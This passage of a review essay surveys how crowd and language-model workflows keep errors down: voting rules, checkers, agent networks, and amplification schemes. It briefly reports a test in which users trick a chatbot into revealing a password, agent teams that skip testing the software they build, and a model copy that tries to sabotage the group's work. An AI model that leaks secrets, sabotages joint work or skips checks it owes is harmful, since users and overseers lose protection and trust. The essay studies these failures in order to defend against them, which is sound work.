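Budgeteer was about 45% cheaper than Soylent's rules, but slightly more expensive than BudgetFix with its best settings. Budgeteer's main advantage is that the requester has to choose only the total budget. The researchers found the best settings for BudgetFix by trying many of them on sentences whose mistakes they already knew, which a requester with new text can't do.

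Bad settings can sharply reduce BudgetFix's accuracy. When Tran-Thanh and colleagues raised its cap on places from two to three and $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.2, accuracy fell to 73%, well below what Soylent's simple rules achieved. Both changes let more candidates through, but at the $1.50 budget they used, the changes also cut the number of finders BudgetFix's formula assigns to each sentence from five to one. The formula was minimising a bound above 100% with both sets of settings, so it's not surprising that its allocations were unreliable.

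Budgeteer used an average of 3.7 fixers on the simplest sentences and 8.0 on the most complex, while BudgetFix used 4.0 and 4.4. Neither paper reports accuracy separately for easy and hard sentences, so we don't know whether the extra money spent on hard ones led to more corrections. Readability scores predicted difficulty poorly. Budgeteer's opening round settled 45% of textbook sentences but only 39% of those from children's stories and 28% of those from terms and conditions, so it makes sense to judge difficulty by how much workers disagree, as Budgeteer does.

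However, this measure fails when a sentence misleads nearly everyone in the same way. The first three finders agree, so Budgeteer treats the sentence as easy and spends the least on it. Workers also left several sentences uncorrected. Accuracy therefore levelled off as the budget grew, even though the algorithm spent a growing share of the money on the hardest sentences.

### Buying answers until they agree

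Barowy, Berger and McGregor's *AUTOMAN* applied a simpler stopping rule to any multiple-choice question. AutoMan is a programming system that lets a programmer put a question to the crowd as if calling an ordinary function. The programmer sets a budget and a confidence level, 95% by default, and the software buys answers until it reaches that level.

If there are $k$ options and $n$ workers guess at random, they all agree with probability $k^{1-n}$. With five options and three workers this is 4%, so AutoMan buys three answers and stops if they match. Otherwise it buys three more, and now five of the six must match. Barowy and colleagues describe a run in which workers had to say which of five cartoon characters didn't belong with the others. Two of the first three chose SpongeBob and one chose Kermit, so AutoMan bought more. One of the new tasks found no taker within 51 minutes, and the software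 doubled the pay from 6 to 12 cents. It had its five matching answers after an hour and ten minutes, for 36 cents. (AutoMan does not pay workers whose answers disagree with the result.)

AutoMan's confidence level measures only confidence that the workers weren't guessing, which is weaker than confidence that they are right. If 70% of workers choose the right answer and the rest all choose the same wrong one, about 7% of unanimous groups of three are wrong. The level also applies to each question separately, so for 95% confidence over a chain of ten questions, AutoMan would have to start by asking for five matching answers instead of three, and for a hundred questions, six. The number grows slowly, as the theory predicts. However, Barowy and colleagues ran no controlled comparison of cost or accuracy, and none of the programs they report used one answer as the input to another question.

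### Asking only the useful questions

A requester can save much more when most of the answers are predictable. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation*, improved Cascade, an existing workflow that uses a crowd to sort a collection into a tree of categories. Workers suggest labels for some of the items, other workers choose the best labels, and a third group judges which labels fit which items. Software then builds the tree from the overlaps between labels. Cascade took about six times as much labour as an expert would need.

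Most of that labour goes into matching labels to items, since workers must check every label against every item. Bragg and colleagues ran their test on 100 items and 33 labels, collecting five votes on each combination, or 165 votes per item. Their improved workflow, Deluge, reached the same accuracy with 16 votes per item, less than 10% of the labour.

Deluge learns how common each label is and which labels tend to occur together. A worker's vote that an item is a person, for example, makes "actor" more likely and "location" less likely. Deluge then picks the question that it estimates will reduce uncertainty the most. With 16 votes per item and 33 possible labels, at least half of the labels get no vote. Deluge can skip those questions because most labels don't fit most items, so "no" is a safe guess.

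The comparison favors Deluge in two ways. First, Cascade accepted a label only if four of the five voters agreed, which gave it an F-score, a measure that counts both missed labels and false ones, of 75%. Accepting a label on three votes out of five would have raised this to 84% with the same votes, while Deluge reached only about 76% with 16 votes per item. Second, those 16 votes exclude the ones the software had already learned its patterns from, which were five votes on every label for the other 99 items. In a very large collection, those initial votes would matter little.

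Much simpler rules saved more than half of the votes. If a label needs four votes out of five, two "no" votes rule it out, so the remaining votes are unnecessary. Stopping at that point gave exactly the same results as Cascade with 56% fewer votes. A slightly riskier rule required three votes out of five to accept a label, but stopped early if the first two votes agreed. It used 58% fewer votes than Cascade and scored 83%.

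Bragg and colleagues also proposed a way to decide when workers have suggested enough labels. Software estimates from the repetitions so far how many new labels further suggestions would bring. If $N$ suggestions have come in, the model expects the next $d$ to add

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\frac{\alpha}{N+\alpha+i}$$

new labels, where a larger $\alpha$ means that workers repeat each other less. With $\alpha = 5$ and 160 suggestions, another 160 would add only three or four. An estimate like this would be valuable at any stage where workers search for candidates. It depends on workers being about equally likely to think of something new for any item, and Bragg and colleagues used a fixed list of labels in their experiments, so they didn't test it.

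### When to pass an item on

All of these methods determine how many answers to buy, but in a workflow the requester must also decide when to send an item to the next stage. *Cost and Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Workflows (Extended Abstract)* (Hélouët, Miklos and Singh, 2021) compares three policies for workflows made up of yes-or-no questions. Its example is a survey of pollinating insects, in which workers discard blurred photographs, classify the rest and pass difficult ones to an expert. The static policy gives every item the same number of workers. The two dynamic policies hire more workers for an item only while its answer is still doubtful. One finishes a whole stage before starting the next, and the other sends each item on as soon as its answer is reliable enough.

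Dynamic hiring cut costs in every case they tried, and according to Hélouët, Miklos and Singh's *Cost and Quality in Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2021), it was also more accurate than static hiring. To the researchers' surprise, finishing each stage first was generally more efficient than sending items on early. One possible reason is that a requester who can see a whole stage's results can spend the remaining money where it is most useful. (Dai and colleagues treat decisions of this kind as planning under uncertainty.)

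### Rechecking only what affects the answer

Some errors make no difference to the final result. Schreiber and Amsterdamer (2026), in *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors (Extended Version)*, use this to decide which database items to recheck. Suppose a database contains ten records, each saying that the same person founded a different company, and the question is whether that person has founded any company. If one record is almost certainly true, rechecking the other nine wastes money. But if checkers have rejected all ten, a single mistaken rejection reverses the answer.

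For each way an answer could be wrong, the MESReduce method calculates the probability that checkers would have produced the labels they did. The highest of these probabilities is the answer's worst-case score. Suppose each label is wrong 10% of the time. If checkers have accepted all ten records, the answer is wrong only if all ten labels are wrong, and the score is $0.1^{10}$. If they have rejected all ten, the most likely way for the answer to be wrong is one mistaken rejection, and the score is $0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 3.9\%$. MESReduce finds the answer with the highest score, has the records behind it rechecked, and repeats until the budget runs out or the scores are low enough.

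The algorithm often has to recheck several records together. If a perfect checker confirms only one of the ten rejections, the worst-case score rises from 3.9% to 4.3%, because any of the other nine could still be wrong and there is one fewer chance for error elsewhere.

In one case study, a cheap language model first labelled the 322 records behind a set of answers about sports teams. With a limit of 100 crowd votes for rechecking, MESReduce raised the F-score of the answers from 94.7% to 98.3%. Rechecking every record just once would have taken more than three times as many votes. Schreiber and Amsterdamer also compared MESReduce with simpler rules on 14 database queries with randomly generated errors, using the worst of 100 runs for each. MESReduce did best on eight queries, and every method scored zero on two. On the other four, a simpler rule that rechecked the records on which the most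 answers depended did best. Knowing how answers depend on records therefore seems to provide much of the benefit, even without the worst-case score.

This approach could help with dropped items, because MESReduce keeps rejected records and can recheck them. In the bridge example, a requester who kept the rejected articles could recheck those that might change the answer. However, the software needs an exact formula in advance for how each item affects the result. It can derive that formula from a database query, but nobody has one when the last step is a person drawing a conclusion from twenty extracts.

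### What the savings are worth in a longer workflow

A 45% saving lets a requester buy 1.8 times as many answers for the same money. Under the lead rule, workers who are right 90% of the time need about 1.7 times as many votes per step in a thousand-step chain as in a ten-step one. If errors are independent, the saving would roughly pay for those extra votes. This is a substantial one-time benefit, but it does not grow with the length of the workflow.

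The number of candidates grows with the length of the workflow. If better filtering reduces $g$ from 1.5 to 1.2, the tenth stage needs 26 tasks instead of 192, but the thirtieth still needs nearly 1,000. BudgetFix and Budgeteer avoid this growth by keeping only one place to correct and then only one correction, but each forced choice is another chance to lose the right answer. They corrected about 85% of sentences in three stages. At that rate, ten such workflows in a row, each needing a right result from the one before, would all succeed about 20% of the time.

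None of these trials measured a workflow of that length. The text-correction trials had three stages, and Deluge's savings all came within one stage of Cascade. BudgetFix never returns to an earlier stage, even when later workers' answers suggest that the finders chose the wrong place. Tran-Thanh and colleagues suggest letting it go back, as the search of a sorted list does after a mistake. Their proofs don't cover workflows with loops, though, and they left the idea to future work.

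## Experiments with language models in place of workers

Researchers can run far longer workflows with language models than with people, because a model call takes seconds and nobody has to be recruited. Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that used the lead rule in a chain of more than a million steps.

### A million moves without an error

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

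MAKER makes every move a separate step. The model receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns a move and the new position, and the next step starts from these, with no record of earlier moves. Within each step, the model is called repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead. Software discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), and asks again.

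All 1,048,575 moves were right. We can't infer much from a single run about how often such a run would succeed, but it includes enough moves to put a tight limit on the error rate per step. If the steps are roughly alike, the chance that a vote gets one wrong is very probably below 3 in a million.

Meyerson and colleagues chose a model by measuring each candidate's error rate on a random sample of moves and using the cost formula to project the price of the full run. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that does no extended reasoning, had the lowest projected price. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors but would have cost more overall. Some reasoning models were so expensive that even if they had made no errors and needed only one vote per move, they would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini with three votes per move.

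According to the lead formula, a three-vote lead is enough for a 95% chance of a perfect run if the error rate per step is below about 0.36%. Without voting, even an error rate of 0.1% would produce about a thousand errors.

### Why blocks of moves cost more

Suppose each call made $m$ moves in a row and the calls voted on whole sequences. If the model gets each move right with probability $p$, a sequence is entirely right with probability $p^m$. Take as its rival a sequence with one particular mistake, which has probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. The right sequence is more likely than the rival by a factor of $p/(1-p)$, exactly as with single moves, so the required lead is the same. But the two sequences together account for only

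$$p^m + (1-p)p^{m-1} = p^{m-1}$$

of the votes. All the other sequences contain some other mistake and support neither side, yet they cost just as much. This is why the cost grows by the factor of $1/p^{m-1}$ given earlier, which is exponential in $m$. With single moves, a mistake wastes one move, whereas with blocks it wastes everything else in the block.

The exponential matters less when the model is very accurate. At 99.9% accuracy per move, blocks of 100 moves would cost only about 10% more than single moves. Blocks of 1,000 would cost 2.7 times as much, and blocks of 10,000 about 22,000 times as much. The formula therefore rules out very long blocks but is only a weak reason to use single moves. A better reason would be that models make more errors per move in long sequences, which the formula leaves out.

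### Errors that several calls shared

If errors were independent and occurred in 0.1% of answers, the first two votes would both be wrong at about one step in the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they accepted long answers and used software to repair bad formatting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misread a stack, concluded that there were three legal moves instead of the one guaranteed by the strategy, and kept rechecking the same pegs until it ran out of space.

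Because these answers were rare, discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of steps where both votes were wrong. A crowd requester could take a similarly cheap precaution against shared errors by discarding answers that took suspiciously long or ignored the instructions.

It did not remove them all. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg held disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. The right move was to take disk 2. In some calls, the model read the list from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. These calls put disk 13 in different places in the list. MAKER compares the new positions as well as the moves, so it counted the same wrong move as two different answers instead of counting those votes together.

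The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more votes afterwards. Still, a lead of three gives little protection at a step like this. If a model is right 60% of the time and its wrong votes all agree, voting until one answer leads by three picks the wrong answer 23% of the time. With more than a few such steps, the run would probably have gone wrong.

### What the puzzle made easy

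Several features of the puzzle helped. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each move was an obvious step, so they knew in advance how to divide the task. Software could compare answers exactly. The model's accuracy was high and did not fall as the number of disks increased. The researchers could measure that accuracy before paying for the full run because they already knew the right answer to every step.

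The researchers acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, and left making plans mostly to future work.

In a preliminary experiment, the model got less of this help and had to find its own way to divide up the task of multiplying large numbers. In some calls it proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and in others it voted on the proposals. It then solved the smallest problems and combined the results in further calls, again with votes. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging because the system voted on the plan as well as the work. But the problems were split only a few levels deep, and multiplication still has one right answer, which makes it easy to tell when two answers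 match.

The product rule fits less well on messier tasks. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined agents that search for information and write up an answer, and found errors in 36.9% of the runs that succeeded. Searching carried relatively little risk given how often agents did it. Missed checks and errors about which candidates to consider were less common but more often accompanied failure, which resembles the crowd evidence on dropped items.

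*MASIF* (2026) studied how groups of agents recover from errors within a run. Agents corrected 20.3% of errors and worked around another 14.3%, mostly without help from other agents. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) notes that dependence between errors can raise accuracy above the product rule when errors cluster on hard cases, as shown earlier, or lower it when handovers introduce new errors. These studies examine how errors arise and spread, so they don't show whether voting on every step would work on tasks where two good answers can look different.

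### When a model sees its own mistakes

MAKER hides the model's earlier answers from it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler task to test what happens when a model can see its earlier answers. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

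Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the seven in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would give the same result, though the actual rate rose as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by editing the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. Even when all the past answers were correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. These extra errors were new mistakes rather than inherited ones, because a turn counted as right if the model correctly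 added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

This is stronger evidence than the crowd experiments offer that bad input makes later work worse. In a chain like this, the error rate can keep rising instead of leveling off.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy also dropped as the researchers added errors. Models trained to reason before answering did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

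Reasoning also made much longer calculations possible. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 additions.

The effect may be much weaker in current systems, since leading models now reason before they answer, but it might persist in harder tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked similar. They warn that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such tasks are wrong.

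Of the remedies tested, showing the model only the last few turns helped a lot. Telling it to recheck its earlier total had mixed results, because rechecking used up space and introduced new arithmetic errors. Majority voting at each turn helped only slightly, even when the votes together used as much compute as written reasoning.

This last result seems to contradict MAKER. A likely explanation is that Sinha and colleagues' voters all saw the same record, including its mistakes, and so tended to make the same errors, while MAKER's voters saw only the current position. Voting probably also helps less when a model can't do the single step reliably without writing out its reasoning. Under either explanation, the number of votes mattered less than how independent and accurate they were.

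### Crowd designs rebuilt from model calls

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt three crowd workflows as chains of model calls: Cascade's method of sorting items into categories, Soylent's method of shortening text, and a story-writing workflow called Mechanical Novel. Human raters preferred the chain's stories to those the model wrote from a single prompt.

The designs needed changes, however. Workers bring different knowledge and tastes to a task, but repeated calls to one model differ only by chance, so designers have to ask for variety explicitly. If a requester replaced Soylent's ten finders with ten calls to the same model, the calls might all mark the same flaws and miss the same ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that models have limited ability to validate their own work. But calls are so much cheaper and faster than workers that a designer can afford many more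 of them.

Even a mediocre checker can be useful if its mistakes vary from one call to the next. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) had one model call produce an answer and several others vote on whether to accept it. If too few approved, the system discarded the answer and generated a new one.

They tried this on two tasks, chosen because the model often failed at them. In the first, GPT-4o mini solved a maths problem, and then a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with an incorrect answer 62% of the time. In the second, a user tried to trick a customer-service chatbot into revealing a password, and succeeded 22% of the time. The table shows the results when at least four of six checkers had to approve.

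| | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers' approval of good answers | 73% | 95% |
| Checkers' approval of bad answers | 21% | 18% |
| Failures without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Failures with checking | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Answers generated per answer accepted | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Cost compared with no checking | 6.6 times | about 11 times |

(The last figure comes from their cost formula, since they report no measured cost for the password task.)

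Watts and Sokol proved that if checkers approve some good answer more often than any bad one, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises, given the best choice of checkers and threshold. Good answers don't have to be common or match each other, so the method suits open-ended tasks where voting on the answers themselves would fail. But if checkers approve one bad answer more often than every good one, a larger panel with a stricter threshold will favour that bad answer.

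Watts and Sokol estimate that shared errors make checking more expensive. If checkers were equally likely to be fooled by every bad answer, each tenfold cut in failures on the maths problem would add 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer. When they allowed some bad answers to be more convincing than others, each tenfold cut added 9.9 times that cost. They calculate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as no checking. That figure depends on a sample of at most 100 answers to one question, which could easily miss a rare bad answer that fools most checkers, and such answers would matter most at a failure rate that low.

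### Networks of agents that check one another

Watts and Sokol's checkers judge one answer at a time. In a larger network, checks overlap, and resolving one claim can help resolve others. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses such networks with density evolution, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes. This method calculates the share of claims still unresolved after each round of messages.

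The simplest case uses parity checks, which report whether the number of true claims in a group is odd or even. Suppose each claim belongs to three groups of six. An agent is responsible for each claim, and a share $\epsilon$ of the agents give no answer. Let $x_t$ be the chance that a claim is still unresolved in a message to one of its checks after round $t$. A check can settle a claim only if it knows the other five. A claim stays unresolved if its own agent was silent and neither of its two other checks could settle it, so

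$$x_{t+1} = \epsilon\left(1-(1-x_t)^5\right)^2.$$

In a very large random network, results change sharply when the share of silent agents, $\epsilon$, passes about 0.43. Repeated rounds resolve essentially every claim when 42% of agents are silent, but at 45% about 32% of claims stay unresolved however long the agents continue. A small improvement in the agents can therefore make a large difference near this threshold and very little elsewhere.

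In practice, a check is often a test that passes only if every part is right, so a failure can identify the faulty part only if all the others are known to be good. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik extend the method to these tests, and to missing reports and lost messages, which they show need separate treatment. For example, if each claim has three checks and 10% of checks fail to report, one claim in a thousand has no working check. If that claim's agent is also silent, better agents elsewhere can't help.

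Smaller networks can also fail to resolve clusters of claims. If two unresolved claims belong to exactly the same groups, neither can be checked until the other is settled. Another check that includes only one of them would solve this, so adding a few well-placed checks can be better than adding more rounds.

The theory assumes that agents and checks give either a correct result or none. This is reasonable for software that verifies formal proofs, where a proof that passes really is valid. It fits poorly with a crowd worker who reports that a shop owner will collect a carpet when a customer will. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik say that their theory doesn't cover confident errors or correlated failures. In practice, the thresholds therefore apply to workflows that have already turned most of their errors into visibly missing answers.

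### Teams that checked less

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that a workflow can fail even when no step is wrong. They asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different agent. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No agent or team could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to favour.

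The teams' software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' software. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview (the most capable model tested), about 35 points with two other models, and 5 and 1 points with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a better or worse team.

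Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, the average gap in the sepsis task was 24 points. It shrank to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. However, the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

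Reviews did not reliably help, whether agents reviewed each other or the manager reviewed everyone, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, then make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, with permission to change any module. A requester who votes on each module would have the same problem as the reviewers. Somebody has to test the whole system, because eight acceptable modules can still make an unacceptable one.

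### How small a step should be

A single agent avoids these handovers, and single agents are getting better at long tasks. In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

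ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time of the time horizons changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for a step in a long chain. If the failure rate were constant over a task, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% success would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 44 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. A requester could give such a model much larger steps than MAKER's, but would need a way to compare or check 44 minutes of work.

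MAKER succeeded with tiny steps because, in the Towers of Hanoi, the current position and the last move are all a worker needs to choose the next move. The running total in Sinha and colleagues' task is sufficient in the same way, so hiding earlier turns did no harm. In the terrorist-plot experiment, however, workers who saw one document at a time threw out the most important one, because its importance was explained only in another document.

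Studies of crowd work found that dividing work into small pieces helps when each piece contains everything the worker needs, and this therefore seems to hold for language models too. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks can be divided this way, and whether anyone could find the right division at a reasonable cost.

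## What amplification would need from its sub-answers

Amplification relies on people being able to divide hard questions into pieces that a weaker answerer can handle. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person may be unable to judge the designs as a whole, but can ask which would be more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Copies of an AI model answer these questions, and the person weighs the answers. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and each of these splits again.

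### Training a model on the team's answers

The model starts out answering at random, so at first the person answers simple questions alone and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model's answers to simple questions to work out answers to slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. This training step is called *distillation*, and it teaches the model to give the answer that the two reached together directly, without splitting the question. By the time they reach a hard question, the model can already answer each sub-question directly, so they don't need to build the full tree of sub-questions.

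Christiano and colleagues tried this on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, using a short program instead of a person to split the questions. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed the program's help only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers note that this doesn't show whether people can split real questions.

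Accuracy slipped a little at each level. The team's answers were slightly less accurate than the model's answers to questions one level down, because each team answer depended on several of those being right. The model was also always less accurate than the team it was copying. These errors were tolerable in the puzzles, where training moved on to larger ones once the model matched at least 85% of the team's answers. That level of agreement would be far too low for a large tree where every answer has to be right.

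### Why reliability falls with each round

If the model gives a bad answer 1% of the time and the person needs ten good sub-answers from it, the team fails about 10% of the time. If the next model learns to reproduce the team's answers, including the failures, a team that needs ten good answers from that model fails about 63% of the time.

As a remedy, proponents of amplification suggest *reliability amplification*, which combines several copies so that the group fails less often than one copy. In the original version, from 2016, three copies discuss the question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves every proposal it finds acceptable, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. The scheme is meant to work even if a failed copy is actively trying to make the group do harm.

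Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a copy fails. Two or more of the three fail with probability of about $3\varepsilon^2$, and then the group has little hope. Exactly one fails with probability of about $3\varepsilon$. If the bad proposal still wins in a fraction $h$ of those cases, the group's failure rate is roughly

$$3\varepsilon h + 3\varepsilon^2.$$

Choosing at random makes $h = 1/3$, so the group is no better than a single copy. If the two good copies always recognise each other's answers as good, $h$ is zero and only the $3\varepsilon^2$ term remains. In this ideal case, the failure rate falls from $\varepsilon$ to $O(\varepsilon^2)$, meaning at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. Imperfect recognition still helps. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $h = 1/30$, the group fails 0.13% of the time.

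### What the copies have to be able to do

The copies must be able to agree on one good answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If copies with different good answers can't recognise that both are good, the bad answer looks like any other, and no voting scheme can bring the failure rate below 1%. This problem arises when the task is to write a transit plan, which can have many good answers, but not when the answer is a year or a label.

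Agreement is harder still when a task takes many actions in a row. Three copies may each have a good plan, but once the group takes the first action of one plan, it depends on the copy that understands the rest. If that copy fails later, the others can't continue. The copies would need to work out a shared plan that any of them could follow.

The copies also need similar abilities. If the failed copy is much cleverer than the others, it can tip the choice between their two acceptable proposals towards the one with a flaw they can't see. With three copies, the chance that at least one has failed is about $3\varepsilon$, so the group could do worse than a single copy. The copies need time as well, because discussing and criticising proposals leaves less time to think about the question.

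Reliability therefore costs some capability, and splitting questions gains capability at the cost of reliability. Suppose a round of splitting raises capability by $\Delta'$ and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, while a round of reliability amplification lowers capability by $\Delta$ and divides the failure rate by $R$. After $m$ rounds of splitting and $n$ of reliability amplification, the model is better in both respects if

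$$m\Delta' > n\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad n\log R > m\log R'.$$

Some choice of $m$ and $n$ satisfies both conditions exactly when

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

With ten sub-answers, $R'$ is about 10. If a model fails 1% of the time, an ideal three-way vote has $R \approx 34$, so the inequality holds as long as the vote reduces capability by less than 1.5 times what a round of splitting adds. If the model fails 10% of the time, $R$ is only 3.6 and the limit drops to 0.55 times.

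Whether simply alternating the two steps works also depends on the starting failure rate. Splitting raises the rate from $\varepsilon$ to about $10\varepsilon$, and the vote then brings it to about $300\varepsilon^2$, which is lower than $\varepsilon$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 300. A rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03%, but a rate of 1% rises to 2.6%.

### A tree with 1,111 answers

Without distillation, the team would have to answer the whole tree. The table gives results for the earlier tree with ten branches, three levels and 1,111 answers, where any wrong answer makes the final one wrong, assuming each answerer errs independently 1% of the time. In the middle columns, all the voters on a question use the same sub-answers. In the last two columns, each voter asks their own sub-questions.

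| Votes per question | Answers (shared) | Success (shared) | Answers (separate) | Success (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,111 | 1 in 70,000 | 1,111 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 72% | 83,793 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5,555 | 99% | 637,755 | 99.999% |

Separate sub-questions are so expensive because the voters multiply at every level. Three voters at the top ask 30 sub-questions, which need 90 answers. Those 90 voters ask 900 sub-questions, and so on, giving

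$$3\,(1 + 30 + 30^2 + 30^3) = 83{,}793.$$

The extra answers add some reliability, since the other two voters can outvote one who received a bad sub-answer. But seven votes per question with shared sub-answers would be more efficient, succeeding 99.96% of the time with only 7,777 answers.

Bernstein and colleagues' rule of thumb is that answerers err 30% of the time in open-ended crowd work. At that rate, the lead rule needs about 30 votes per question for a 95% chance of success. This comes to 33,330 answers if voters share sub-answers and around 810 million if they don't. At 1 cent per answer, the first would cost $333 and the second about $8 million.

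Sharing sub-answers requires the voters to agree on which questions to ask. If one worker writes the list for everybody, a bad list gives every voter who relies on it the same error. The requester could put the lists to a vote too, which adds 111 steps to the tree and lowers the success rate with three votes from 72% to 69%. That drop is small, but it assumes that voters can agree on a list. A transit question has many sensible lists of ten sub-questions, and two workers will hardly ever write the same one, so choosing a list is another case of many good answers and a few bad ones.

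### What distillation does to the bill

Distillation removes most of this cost. Since the model answers each sub-question directly, a team needs only ten model answers and one person to combine them. Three separate teams need 33 answers per training question, however deep the tree would have been. The requester pays this again for every training question in every round, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of exponentially. (In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a second model learned to imitate the program that split the questions, so most of the combining was cheap as well.)

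The model has to learn extremely accurately. Suppose the person errs 1% of the time, three teams vote, and the model learns their verdicts perfectly. Its error rate is 0.03% after the first round and 0.11% after the sixth. It would grow out of control after about fifteen rounds, but never would if the person erred less than about 0.85% of the time. If the model also learns one answer in a thousand wrongly in each round, its error rate reaches 0.5% after three rounds and 17% after six.

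Even this is optimistic, because it treats the learned errors as independent. Distillation saves answers, but it can turn occasional mistakes into shared ones, because copies of one model have all learned the same things. If one copy learned a wrong answer, the others are likely to give it too.

### Sub-questions that every copy gets wrong

Reliability amplification can't help with a question on which every copy fails. A clever argument that can persuade one copy to sabotage the work can also persuade ten. If 0.1% of sub-questions mislead every copy, the tree with 1,111 answers has at most a 33% chance of getting them all right.

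*Security amplification* is the proposed answer. It means combining copies into a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them. The idea is to break each question into pieces so simple that no single piece can contain a harmful argument. To make "simple" precise, imagine a harmless procedure that generates questions at random, and let $\mu(Q)$ be the chance that it produces question $Q$. The complexity of $Q$ is then

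$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

Half the time, the procedure invents a question and then outputs one of its sub-questions. A sub-question that could come from many different questions therefore turns up often and counts as simple. For example, a request for the date of an event might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. With 16 sub-questions per question, a sub-question is simpler than the original if the chance of correctly guessing the original from it is at most 1 in 32.

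The scheme works only if the simplest harmful question is more complex than the pieces at the bottom of the tree. Researchers could partly test this by having ten people each write a question every 30 seconds for a working year, which would produce about two million questions. If the writers deliberately looked for harmful ones, this might be as good a test as 100 million random questions. According to the original proposal, 100 million random questions are probably safe for a careful person and $10^{30}$ are probably unsafe, but it is unclear where between them the danger starts. These figures are guesses, since nobody has run the search.

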